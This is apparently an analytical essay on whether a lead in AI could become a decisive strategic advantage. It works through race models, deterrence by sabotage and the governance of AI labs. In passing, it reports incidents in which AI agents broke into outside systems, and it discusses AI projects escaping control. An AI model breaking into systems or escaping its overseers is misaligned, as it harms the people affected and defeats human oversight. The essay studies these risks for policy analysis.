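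A leader with a speed advantage of 1.9 would gain almost 11 steps on its rival in a year, and the gap between them should also have widened visibly. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag of open-weight models at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for December is also about three months. These figures use different indexes, and many of the followers are Chinese labs with far fewer chips. Followers may save time by copying what has already worked. It is also possible that AI has only recently become useful enough in research for extra chips to matter so much, in which case the past lag would not be a reliable basis for predicting future ones. Parrack expects computing power to speed up research more and more as AI improves.

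RAND's simulations follow a leader and a follower, each with its own AI capability, use of AI in the economy, and computing infrastructure. A lead can compound because better AI speeds up AI research, because wide use produces data that improves the models, or because income from AI pays for more chips. Across 4,000 combinations of assumptions, between 40% and 60% ended in a decisive economic advantage, depending on how long the initial lead lasted and how quickly capital could adjust. Of those that did, 96% involved AI speeding up its own progress. These percentages depend on which assumptions the simulations included, so they are not forecasts.

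In model runs where AI sped up its own progress, the median time to a 100-fold income gap was about 10 years, though some runs took only three. In runs where growth came from accumulating chips and income, the median was about 14.5 years. Rivals can therefore have several years to respond even as a lead compounds, but early responses work better. A policy of slowing the leader's research and limiting its growth, introduced when the leader's income was already five times the follower's, prevented a decisive outcome in over 90% of the accumulation runs but only 12% of the runs driven by self-improving AI. The model tracks income but leaves out military power, alliances and third countries.

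### Turning a lead into power

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts without threatening their nuclear deterrents, for instance by using much better drones or a cyberweapon able to destroy critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralize those deterrents, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile missile launcher or by shooting down whatever the other side fired. Only a strategic monopoly meets Bostrom's definition when the rival has nuclear weapons.

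One objection is that conversion is slow. A model may design a better interceptor in an afternoon, but people still have to test it, build thousands and train crews to use them. In the worked example the leader had at most 9 months, while major weapons programs usually take many years.

One reply, from Anthropic's paper, is that a government could field a new AI capability in "weeks, not years". This is convincing for the paper's examples of targeting, coordinating drone swarms and finding software vulnerabilities, which are all largely matters of software. When Anthropic's Mythos model turned out to be able to find and combine software flaws by itself, no new factory was needed to use it. The paper argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure.

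The reply works less well for the weapons that a strategic monopoly would require. Tracking submarines requires sensors spread across an ocean, and stopping a large missile attack requires many interceptors. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would speed up all later military research. Faster research would shorten design but not necessarily production, unless AI had transformed manufacturing too. On present evidence, a lead of a few months could plausibly give a state a dangerous period of superiority in cyberspace. Disarming a nuclear power would require a much longer lead or technology that can do something nobody can yet describe.

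Political power might be easier to gain at home than abroad. Anthropic's paper argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this need. A government that no longer needed willing police would be harder to overthrow, though it would still be far from dominating the world.

### Rivals who copy, steal or attack

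Technological leads have usually eroded. A RAND paper cites Britain's monopoly on industrial machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors, both of which faded as others imitated them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Followers can learn from published research, hire experienced staff, or train a model on the answers of a better one (distillation). They can also steal a model's weights. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by such means, and says that labs are not on track to secure themselves against a state.

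Defenders of the decisive-lead view can reply that copying a model does not give a rival the leader's chips. By Parrack's estimate, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies if both sides had the same model, and it could use them in its economy and, if necessary, its military. A leader that fears imitation also has a reason to withhold its model from sale, because a model that nobody outside the lab can use is difficult to distill. But withholding a model does little to stop a spy from stealing it, and an advantage in numbers has to be very large to overcome a nuclear deterrent.

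Rivals might also attack before the lead becomes decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one state's bid for dominance threatens its rivals' survival, whether the project succeeds or escapes control. The rivals can sabotage it, starting with covert operations that spoil training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centers. Each state knows this, so none dares to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the AI powers, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

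*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) replies that the threat works only while states can see each other's projects and damage them. Both conditions probably hold today, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, housed in buildings that are hard to hide. That could change if training needed fewer chips or projects became more secure. The level of security is also hard to get right, because it must keep out terrorists but not foreign governments. And the attacked state may treat a strike on a data center as an act of war.

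The threat of attack makes a decisive advantage harder to achieve, but it could make the belief that one is possible more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. In both cases, people considered violence because of what a rival might be able to do later.

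### What decision makers say about winning

Even if objections to the premises show that a decisive advantage is unlikely, labs and governments may not behave as if it is unlikely, because they act on what they believe.

Some prominent people have described the stakes much as Bostrom did. Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, joined Hendrycks in comparing a country with the only superintelligence to the Conquistadors who overran the Aztecs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. He argued that every month of lead would also matter for safety. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

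Anthropic's position is more mixed. It says in its paper that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that an advantage in computing power compounds into a durable lead. But it expects a continuing contest rather than a race that one side conclusively wins. In effect, it accepts that leads grow and convert into power, but not that they become final. Anthropic also asks for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would hurt its Chinese competitors, so its commercial interests and its stated fears support the same policy.

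The belief in a decisive lead seems to be strongest in Washington. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says many people, particularly American policymakers and think tanks, believe that whoever first builds something like human-level general AI "wins". This is one magazine's description rather than a survey, and official policy does not follow the idea consistently. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan is called *Winning the Race*, but it also promotes exports of American AI technology, which a government would have reason to keep at home if it expected to dominate the world by being the only one with the best AI.

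Evidence about Beijing's views is weaker, since much of it comes from Americans. Aschenbrenner wrote of what would happen once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up" to human-level AI, which implies he thought it had not yet done so. Anthropic says that Chinese military strategists see AI as the way to catch up with and then surpass the American armed forces, but it also describes a government program that stresses the use of AI throughout the economy. A state can want better weapons and more productive factories without believing that a single breakthrough would give it a decisive advantage.

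Some of what lab leaders say also fits poorly with a belief that every month is decisive. Parrack notes that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have all called for pacing AI development, after incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. They may doubt that a short lead would be decisive, fear losing control of AI more than losing the race, or expect a general slowdown to preserve their own lead. Each explanation implies a different response if one company suddenly pulled ahead. Investors and governments could respond in other ways. Shareholders might still ask about next year's revenue when a defense ministry had already begun to treat the same lab as a military asset.

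## How a larger prize changes a race between labs

The earlier example of the low-prize and high-prize labs treated each lab as if it decided alone, but real labs have to consider what their competitors will do. Economists study this with race models, in which several competitors choose how fast or how carefully to work. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. The prize is what the winner receives and the others do not. A belief that a lead in AI could bring dominance makes the prize larger, and a race model can show how that change alone would affect the labs' conduct.

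### Rivalry, information and safety

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that was published in a journal in 2016, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Much of the later work on AI races builds on this model. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions always slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster.

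Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity therefore represents the size of the prize, because it measures how much more a team values winning than losing to a rival.

A team that cuts its safety level slightly has a better chance of winning but a worse chance of surviving its own victory. Safety settles where the two effects balance. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, *n* teams settle on a safety level of

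*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or on complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More enmity and more teams both reduce safety. A larger *µ* increases it, because when teams differ a lot in capability, cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. For two teams and a *µ* of 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
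|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the first row, doubling the enmity raises the chance of disaster from zero to about 50%. Information also increases the danger in this model, because a team that knows it is weak takes large risks to keep up, and a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. The leading American labs can follow one another's public benchmark scores, which are often close, so their situation is more like the bottom row than the top.

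The model is very simple, though. The teams choose once, they have no customers, and nothing they do takes any time.

### A contest over arrival dates

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds time and computing power. In its model, *N* labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research throughout the period. A further 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

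More research brings an earlier arrival date, *T*, but with diminishing returns. Halving a lab's research share from 50% to 25% delays arrival only from 18 months to 22.1, partly because the lab's supply of chips keeps growing in the meantime.

Each lab's work also risks a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab. The cumulative hazard, *H*, is this risk summed over all the labs and the whole takeoff period. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−*H*), so an *H* of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe. In Gan's baseline, slower development is safer because safety research has more time to accumulate before the most dangerous models arrive.

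The labs compete for a prize, and lab *n* wins it with probability

*pₙ* = exp(−*κTₙ*) / [exp(−*κT*₁) + … + exp(−*κT_N*)].

*κ* (kappa) measures how much arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. When *κ* is zero, chance alone decides the winner, and when it is very high, the first lab to arrive almost always wins. Gan uses 0.075 a month, at which a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would win 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

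Each lab tries to maximize

*Uₙ* = exp(−*H*) × exp(−*rTₙ*) × (*Πpₙ* + *B*).

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens. The second is the reduction in value from waiting, where *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. In the last factor, *Π* (capital pi) is the prize and *B* is what each surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins.

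Suppose there are three labs, the prize is three times *B*, and *r* is 0.25%. One lab considers arriving a month later than planned:

1. Its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points. Since the prize is 3*B*, this costs it 0.05*B*.
2. Its whole stake is a third of the prize plus *B*, or 2*B*, so it loses 2.5% of its stake. Waiting costs another 0.25%, for a total of 2.75%.
3. In return, the delay makes catastrophe less likely. Let *V* be the amount by which the cumulative hazard would fall if all three labs delayed by a month. One lab's delay achieves only a third of that.
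4. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if a third of *V* is at least 2.75%, which means that *V* must be at least 8.25%.

The same reasoning for any number of labs gives the racing condition,

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *π* (small pi) is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, *Π*/(*Π* + *NB*). Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. In the baseline, *V* is larger when the labs are moving fast, so they slow down until it has fallen to the hurdle and then stop slowing. A higher hurdle means a faster race.

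The baseline hurdle of about 8.3% a month has three parts. The cost of waiting contributes 0.25 percentage points. Another 0.50 arises because each lab ignores the two-thirds of the hazard that it does not cause, and the remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize. A common rule that set the same research share for every lab would remove the last two parts and lower the hurdle to 0.25% a month, because no lab would lose its place by slowing down and the rule would take the whole hazard into account.

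| Three labs | Hurdle, % a month | Research share | Takeoff period, months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Racing, but speed does not help to win | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Racing, contest half as decisive (*κ* halved) | 4.5 | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Racing, baseline | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, contest twice as decisive (*κ* doubled) | 15.8 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

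These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The three labs, the 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed the discount rate and the prize's share, then chose *κ* so that the racing labs would put exactly 50% of their computing power into research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race that fast despite so much danger, but it does not predict how fast they will race.

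The contest also matters less when the research is less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule, but only 39% if each lab already counts the full hazard of its own research, for an average of 65%. If the chance is 25%, the average falls to 44%. Below about 12%, labs' research share would exceed 50% even without a contest, because labs are impatient and don't count the full hazard.

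### Raising the prize

Gan's prize is commercial leadership, and a lab that loses keeps a valuable business. To see what the prospect of dominance might do, let the prize rise from 3 to 30 times what each lab keeps in any case, and leave everything else alone. The prize's share, *π*, rises from 0.5 to 30/33, or 0.91. The hurdle becomes

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.91 ≈ 14.4% a month.

In Gan's calculations with four labs, a hurdle of 10.6% is enough to push research to its ceiling of 95% of computing power, with the other 5% reserved for safety. A hurdle of 14.4% therefore puts the three labs at the ceiling too. The share of computing power they use to serve customers would fall from 45% to zero.

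A much smaller increase would have had the same effect. A prize six times what each lab keeps gives a hurdle of about 10.8%, so in this model the labs' conduct changes completely when the prize doubles and does not change further as the prize grows. Forecasters who expect labs to move gradually away from commercial behavior as the stakes rise could miss the change.

The effect on the race is much smaller. The takeoff period shortens from 18 months to 14.6, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to 81%. Customers lose everything so that each lab can finish about three months sooner, and no lab gains on the others because they all do the same.

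Only the size of the prize relative to *B* matters. If *Π* and *B* both grew tenfold, each lab would have ten times as much to win but also ten times as much to lose in a catastrophe, and the hurdle would stay at 8.3%. A boom that made every AI company richer would therefore not speed up this race, but a belief that the losers would be left with nothing would, even if the winner's gains stayed the same. Since *π* cannot exceed 1, the hurdle cannot exceed about 15.8% unless *κ* also rises. It might well rise, because if a lead of a few months could settle the outcome for good, arriving early would matter much more than it does in a market where customers can switch to a later model.

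The calculation has a serious weakness as a prediction about real labs because it leaves customer revenue out of the payoff, so a lab in this model loses nothing by turning customers away. Real labs need cash for chips, so they could approach the 95% ceiling only with large reserves or outside funding. If the payoff included revenue, the hurdle would still rise with the prize, but the labs would probably stop well short of the ceiling.

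The labs in this model also commit to one research share for the whole period, so they cannot slow down on the condition that others do, or speed up to punish a lab that broke an agreement.

### When competitors can respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any moment and react to each other. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research and public preparedness, advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the companies' maximum speed. There is no danger while the leading company is at or below the threshold. While it is past the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both companies' profits. The companies can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold.

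A company's profit grows at a rate *α* (alpha) when it advances at full speed and shrinks at a rate *β* (beta) when its rival does. Suppose *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is a half. Profits grow at a rate of 1 if both companies race and 0.5 if both pace, so racing adds 0.5 to each company's growth rate. In general, it adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The outcome depends on how this gain compares with the hazard, here a constant rate of disaster once the leader has passed the safety threshold:

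- If the hazard is below 0.5, racing pays even after allowing for disaster, and the companies cannot sustain pacing.
- Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium. Both companies would prefer to pace, but a company that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.
- Above 1, only pacing survives. The upper limit is (1 − *g*)*α*, the growth a company gives up by slowing down on its own, and the danger is now so great that slowing down pays even if the rival keeps racing.

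In the middle region, the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a company with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing. The leader earns about 1.5% less than it would have by racing. Slowing down would have been the better choice if the rival had been willing to pace after catching up. Two otherwise identical pairs of companies could therefore behave in opposite ways if the companies in only one pair trust each other.

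Pacing also depends on where the companies start. If they are far beyond the safety threshold, they lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so they keep racing even when they would have paced from a safer position. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, the danger is greater, or the companies are more patient. It is harder to sustain when they can hide their progress from each other.

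A larger prize changes this model in two ways, which have opposite effects on pacing. If a company's own progress becomes more valuable, and *α* rises from 2 to 3, the lower limit rises from 0.5 to 1 and the upper one from 1 to 1.5. A hazard of 0.9, which used to allow pacing, then allows only racing. If instead a rival's progress becomes more harmful, and *β* rises from 1 to 1.5, the upper limit stays at 1 but the lower one falls to 0.25. A hazard of 0.4, which used to allow only racing, then allows pacing as well. When each company's progress mostly hurts the other, they gain little by racing side by side and so lose little by agreeing to slow down.

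This result is less encouraging for a contest over dominance than the rivals' strong reasons to fear each other would suggest, because neither company in the model can ever win for good. Pacing survives in the model because a company that breaks away knows the other will respond by racing. If a short sprint could bring a decisive strategic advantage, that response would come too late to deter anyone. The model therefore describes competition for profit better than a contest that one side could win permanently.

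### What the loser gets, and who can prevent the disaster

Three other models concern states more than companies and differ mainly in how they treat disaster and losing the race. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the policy debate in a way they call mathematically neutral. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses careful or accelerated development. If either accelerates, both face an expected harm of *c* from accidents, misuse or war.

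Let *F* be what the first country to build AGI receives and *S* what the second receives. Let *y*, which is less than 0.5, be the chance that a careful country beats an accelerating one. A country that accelerates against a careful rival then gains (0.5 − *y*)(*F* − *S*). If this gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the gain is less than *c*, they are in a coordination game, in which each wants to match the other, and mutual care is as stable as mutual acceleration.

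For example, let *F* be 10, *S* be 4, *y* be 0.2 and *c* be 2. The gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 6, or 1.8, which is less than *c*, so both countries can remain careful. If *F* rises to 30, the gain becomes 7.8 and each country accelerates. Lowering what the second country gets would also increase the gain from accelerating.

A second version of the model adds income that the countries earn before AGI arrives. Suppose that, against a careful rival, careful development earns a country 1 more per round than acceleration, perhaps because buyers value reliability. With the larger prize, accelerating still brings a net gain of 7.8 − 2, or 5.8. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, most rounds bring only income, and both countries can remain careful. Once the chance passes about 15%, the prize outweighs the income and care breaks down. This can happen simply because the countries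 come to believe that the end of the race is closer, even if the market and the prize stay the same. But if rapid releases bring in more money than careful ones, which is often true of AI companies, income and the prize both encourage acceleration from the beginning.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that states could have selfish reasons to stop racing. In its model, two states choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a state that pauses avoids this risk but is less likely to win. The main difference from Armstrong and colleagues' model is that losing control can be far worse than losing the race.

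For two equally capable states, the formulas from Roussel and colleagues give two thresholds, both of which depend on how much better it is to win than to lose. The table gives all values as multiples of the value of a safe victory, and uses the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that they illustrate.

| Winner's advantage over the loser | A mutual pause can last if lost control costs at least | Each state pauses whatever the other does if it costs at least |
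|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| 1 (the loser gets nothing) | 1.6 | 8.9 |

Below the first threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on trust, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. A larger advantage for the winner raises both thresholds, so states must fear a catastrophe more before they will stop. If one state is well ahead, it may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because this is its only chance of overtaking.

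Roussel and colleagues think states increasingly fear losing control, and cite opinion polls, open letters from scientists and the creation of government safety institutes. This is weak evidence about the thresholds, because polls of the public do not show how presidents or generals would weigh a catastrophe against a defeat. Two of the seven researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

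Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Suppose that a working AGI would be worth 4 to the first side to deploy it and nothing to the other. Deploying it costs 1. There is an 80% chance that it is safe and a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each side 20. A side that deploys first can expect

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = −1.8.

A side that lets its rival go first can expect −0.2 × 20, or −4. Each side therefore prefers to deploy, although it expects to be worse off than if AGI did not exist. If the disaster were ten times as bad, a side could expect −37.8 from deploying and −40 from letting its rival go first, so deploying would still be better by 2.2. The severity of the disaster doesn't affect the choice because each side faces the same risk of it either way.

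Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, both sides rush to deploy once a working AGI is worth more than 1.25, but the venture is worth its risks only above 6.25. With the larger disaster, the second threshold rises to 51.25 while the first stays at 1.25, so more races are irrational but both sides still rush whenever they would have before.

The incentive to deploy first grows if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a side believes its rival's AGI would have only a 70% chance of being safe. Letting the rival go first would then bring −6 instead of −4, so deploying first is better by 4.2. With the larger disaster, it is better by 22.2. Fear of a larger catastrophe therefore gives each side more reason to hurry, and the people who worry most about the danger may race hardest.

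The result depends on the assumption that someone will deploy AGI, so each side chooses only between going first and watching its rival go first. If waiting meant that AGI stayed undeployed, waiting would bring zero, which is better than −1.8, and neither side would act. Tan contrasts the race with nuclear deterrence for this reason, since a country that does not launch its missiles can usually expect peace to continue. Abraham and colleagues allow both countries to hold back. Tan explains the disagreement by saying that they describe the choice before a race begins, while Tan's model applies once it is under way.

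Tan's conclusion also weakens when the loser gets more. If the loser received half the value of a safe AGI, each side would rather wait and let the other pay for deployment, and the suicide region would disappear. Tan therefore recommends agreements to share the proceeds. But money from AI is easier to share than military dominance, because a winner who dominated everyone else could stop paying.

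The models' different treatments of danger do much to explain why they disagree:

| Model | What losing brings | What one side achieves by holding back alone |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Between the full value of success and nothing | Less danger only if it still wins |
| Gan | A business without the prize | Less danger from its own share of the hazard |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Lower but continuing profits | Safety, if it leads, until its rival passes the threshold |
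| Abraham and colleagues | The second mover's payoff | No reduction in danger if the other accelerates |
| Roussel and colleagues | Between the full value of a safe win and nothing | Less danger only if it still wins |
| Tan | Almost nothing | No reduction in danger |

None of these assumptions holds for every lab at all times. For a while, a lab with a clear lead can keep the most dangerous models from existing, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. A lab that is level with four others cannot do this, and Tan's account may fit it better, at least if its leaders are sure that someone else will go ahead. Leads among American labs are so short that the same company could move from one situation to the other within weeks.

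The models also change one factor at a time, whereas a belief in decisive advantage would probably change several. An AI powerful enough to bring dominance might also be harder to control, so the harm from a disaster could grow along with the prize. In the RAND example, multiplying both the gap between first and second place and the harm from a disaster by ten does not change the countries' choices. Careful development breaks down if the prize grows faster than the harm, and becomes easier to sustain if the harm grows faster. Two people could therefore agree that a lead would be decisive but respond in opposite ways, if one expects to control superintelligence easily and the other expects to lose control of it.

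Theory therefore gives good reason to expect labs to behave differently when a decisive advantage appears possible, but it does not settle whether they will speed up or slow down. A larger prize by itself usually favors speed, most clearly when losers keep little and rivals are unlikely to hold back. Greater fear of disaster can favor slowing down, but only if slowing down would make the disaster less likely. The calls for pacing from Amodei, Altman and Musk are compatible with either racing or slowing down. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of them would welcome a rule that bound everyone but would keep racing until one existed. In a coordination game, a credible assurance that the others were slowing down would be enough for each to slow down too.

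## Whether labs already act on motives other than profit

Several of the people who run the labs believed in a version of decisive advantage before they had anything to sell. In the race models, labs come to that belief later, and it changes how they behave. If lab leaders already act on views about who should hold powerful AI, part of the labs' record is also evidence of how they would act when a decisive advantage appears possible, and their conduct may change less than it does in the models.

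Proof that labs sometimes ignore profit is not enough to support the argument, because they can do so for reasons unrelated to power over rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists overconfident founders and a race for market share among the distortions in the AI industry. Either could make a lab move faster than its owners' interests justify.

### Founding purposes

OpenAI's founders were discussing something close to a decisive strategic advantage years before ChatGPT existed. They started OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, worried about who would build powerful AI first. In an email from Elon Musk's later lawsuit against the company, Sam Altman proposed the project to Musk and argued that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. In 2017 another founder, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that OpenAI should prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and objected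 to a structure that would have let Musk become the dictator.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise amounts to an enmity of zero toward a careful rival in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A purely commercial lab would have little reason to make it, since the lab would give up its market just as it became most valuable.

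Under a second clause, Microsoft, OpenAI's main early investor, would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026). OpenAI had therefore planned, in a contract, to stop acting as an ordinary supplier to Microsoft at about the point where dominance might become possible. The clause appears to have ended on April 27, 2026.

OpenAI's promise to step aside has also had little effect. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that AI might surpass everyone within one to two years. Anyone who accepted that forecast and Anthropic's description of itself as the careful lab would have thought the condition for stepping aside was nearly met. OpenAI kept competing. It can reply that the forecast was wrong or that Anthropic does not share its values, and because OpenAI judges both points itself,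 the clause never constrained it much. Euronews (2026) found no mention of stepping aside in the principles that OpenAI published that April. On his personal blog the same month, Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. That proposal also suits OpenAI's commercial interest in selling AI to as many people as it can.

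Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021 over a disagreement about who should control AI. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, cites former employees who said the group thought OpenAI's leaders neglected safety and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some of these sources also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why people with these fears would build the technology themselves. He argues that if they abstained, humanity would lose the benefits or authoritarian powers would get AI instead. He also argues that a lab that builds carefully and still succeeds commercially can make safety something companies compete on, which he calls a "race to the top". OpenAI reasoned similarly in its charter, arguing that advocacy alone would not be enough and that it had to be at the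 cutting edge.

A lab has reason to lead the field whether it is pursuing profit or its mission, and leading takes chips, staff and revenue. It would do most of the same things for either motive, which supports the idea that a change of motive might alter little. This overlap also makes the idea hard to test, because ordinary commercial success fits both motives.

The one clear effect of the founders' fears has been to add a competitor. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where nobody knows any team's capability, going from four teams to five lowers safety by a fifth, unless the teams were already completely safe. Anthropic could answer that the model omits the safety practices that rivals copy from one another.

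Axios quotes Amodei as saying he is terrified of AI-enabled authoritarianism and sees China as the country most likely to overtake the United States. He also calls AI companies "the next tier of risk" because they control data centers and frontier models and could use their products to manipulate millions of people. Yet he presents his plan for pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

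Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock listing and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't establish Amodei's motive, because someone who believed that the careful lab must stay in front would also favor proposals that kept it there.

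### Who can decide

A founder's beliefs matter only if the founder can act on them. Control differs a good deal among the five American labs:

| Lab | Legal form | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | An independent trust and the seven founders |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Alphabet's shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes |
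| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Part of Meta, an ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes |
| SpaceXAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | Elon Musk, with most of the votes |

The OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the company in a 2025 restructuring, and one of its committees can halt a release on safety grounds. But largely the same people sit on the Foundation's board and the company's. OpenAI's nonprofit board had even more formal power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. The directors had the legal right to put the mission first, but they could not do so when the staff and the main investor opposed them.

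Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five members, none with a financial stake in the company. Ortutay reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors and that the founders, who hold a majority of the general vote, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders will probably control must consent to the appointment. The trust might therefore be unable to remove a majority of the board in a dispute with the founders. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he regards as a body for good governance more than for AI safety.

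Under Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. But the board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). This is the argument for racing that leads both sides to deploy in Tan's model. The rule gives other people a chance to reject it, although the founders choose some of those people.

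Zuckerberg and Musk face no comparable body. Zuckerberg's control let Meta spend tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality while shareholders complained, so a founder can forgo profit for years for reasons unrelated to dominance. If either man became convinced that a lead in AI would be decisive, he could change his company's course immediately. At Google, the decision belongs to the parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking more legal independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Their views on who should hold powerful AI are therefore a poor guide to what Alphabet would do.

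### Anthropic's stock listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after what Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, calls the largest stock listing ever. The company offered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The offering and a private sale to seven suppliers and other technology companies raised about $117 billion after costs, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

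New shareholders usually press for profit, but the money from the listing also makes Anthropic less dependent on customers and better able to afford a long retreat from the market. Its reserves at the end of September would have covered about two years of operating expenses without any revenue. With the new money, excluding $12.5 billion that Google and AMD had already promised, they would cover more than three and a half years at the same rate of spending. The true period is shorter because Anthropic's computing bills are rising.

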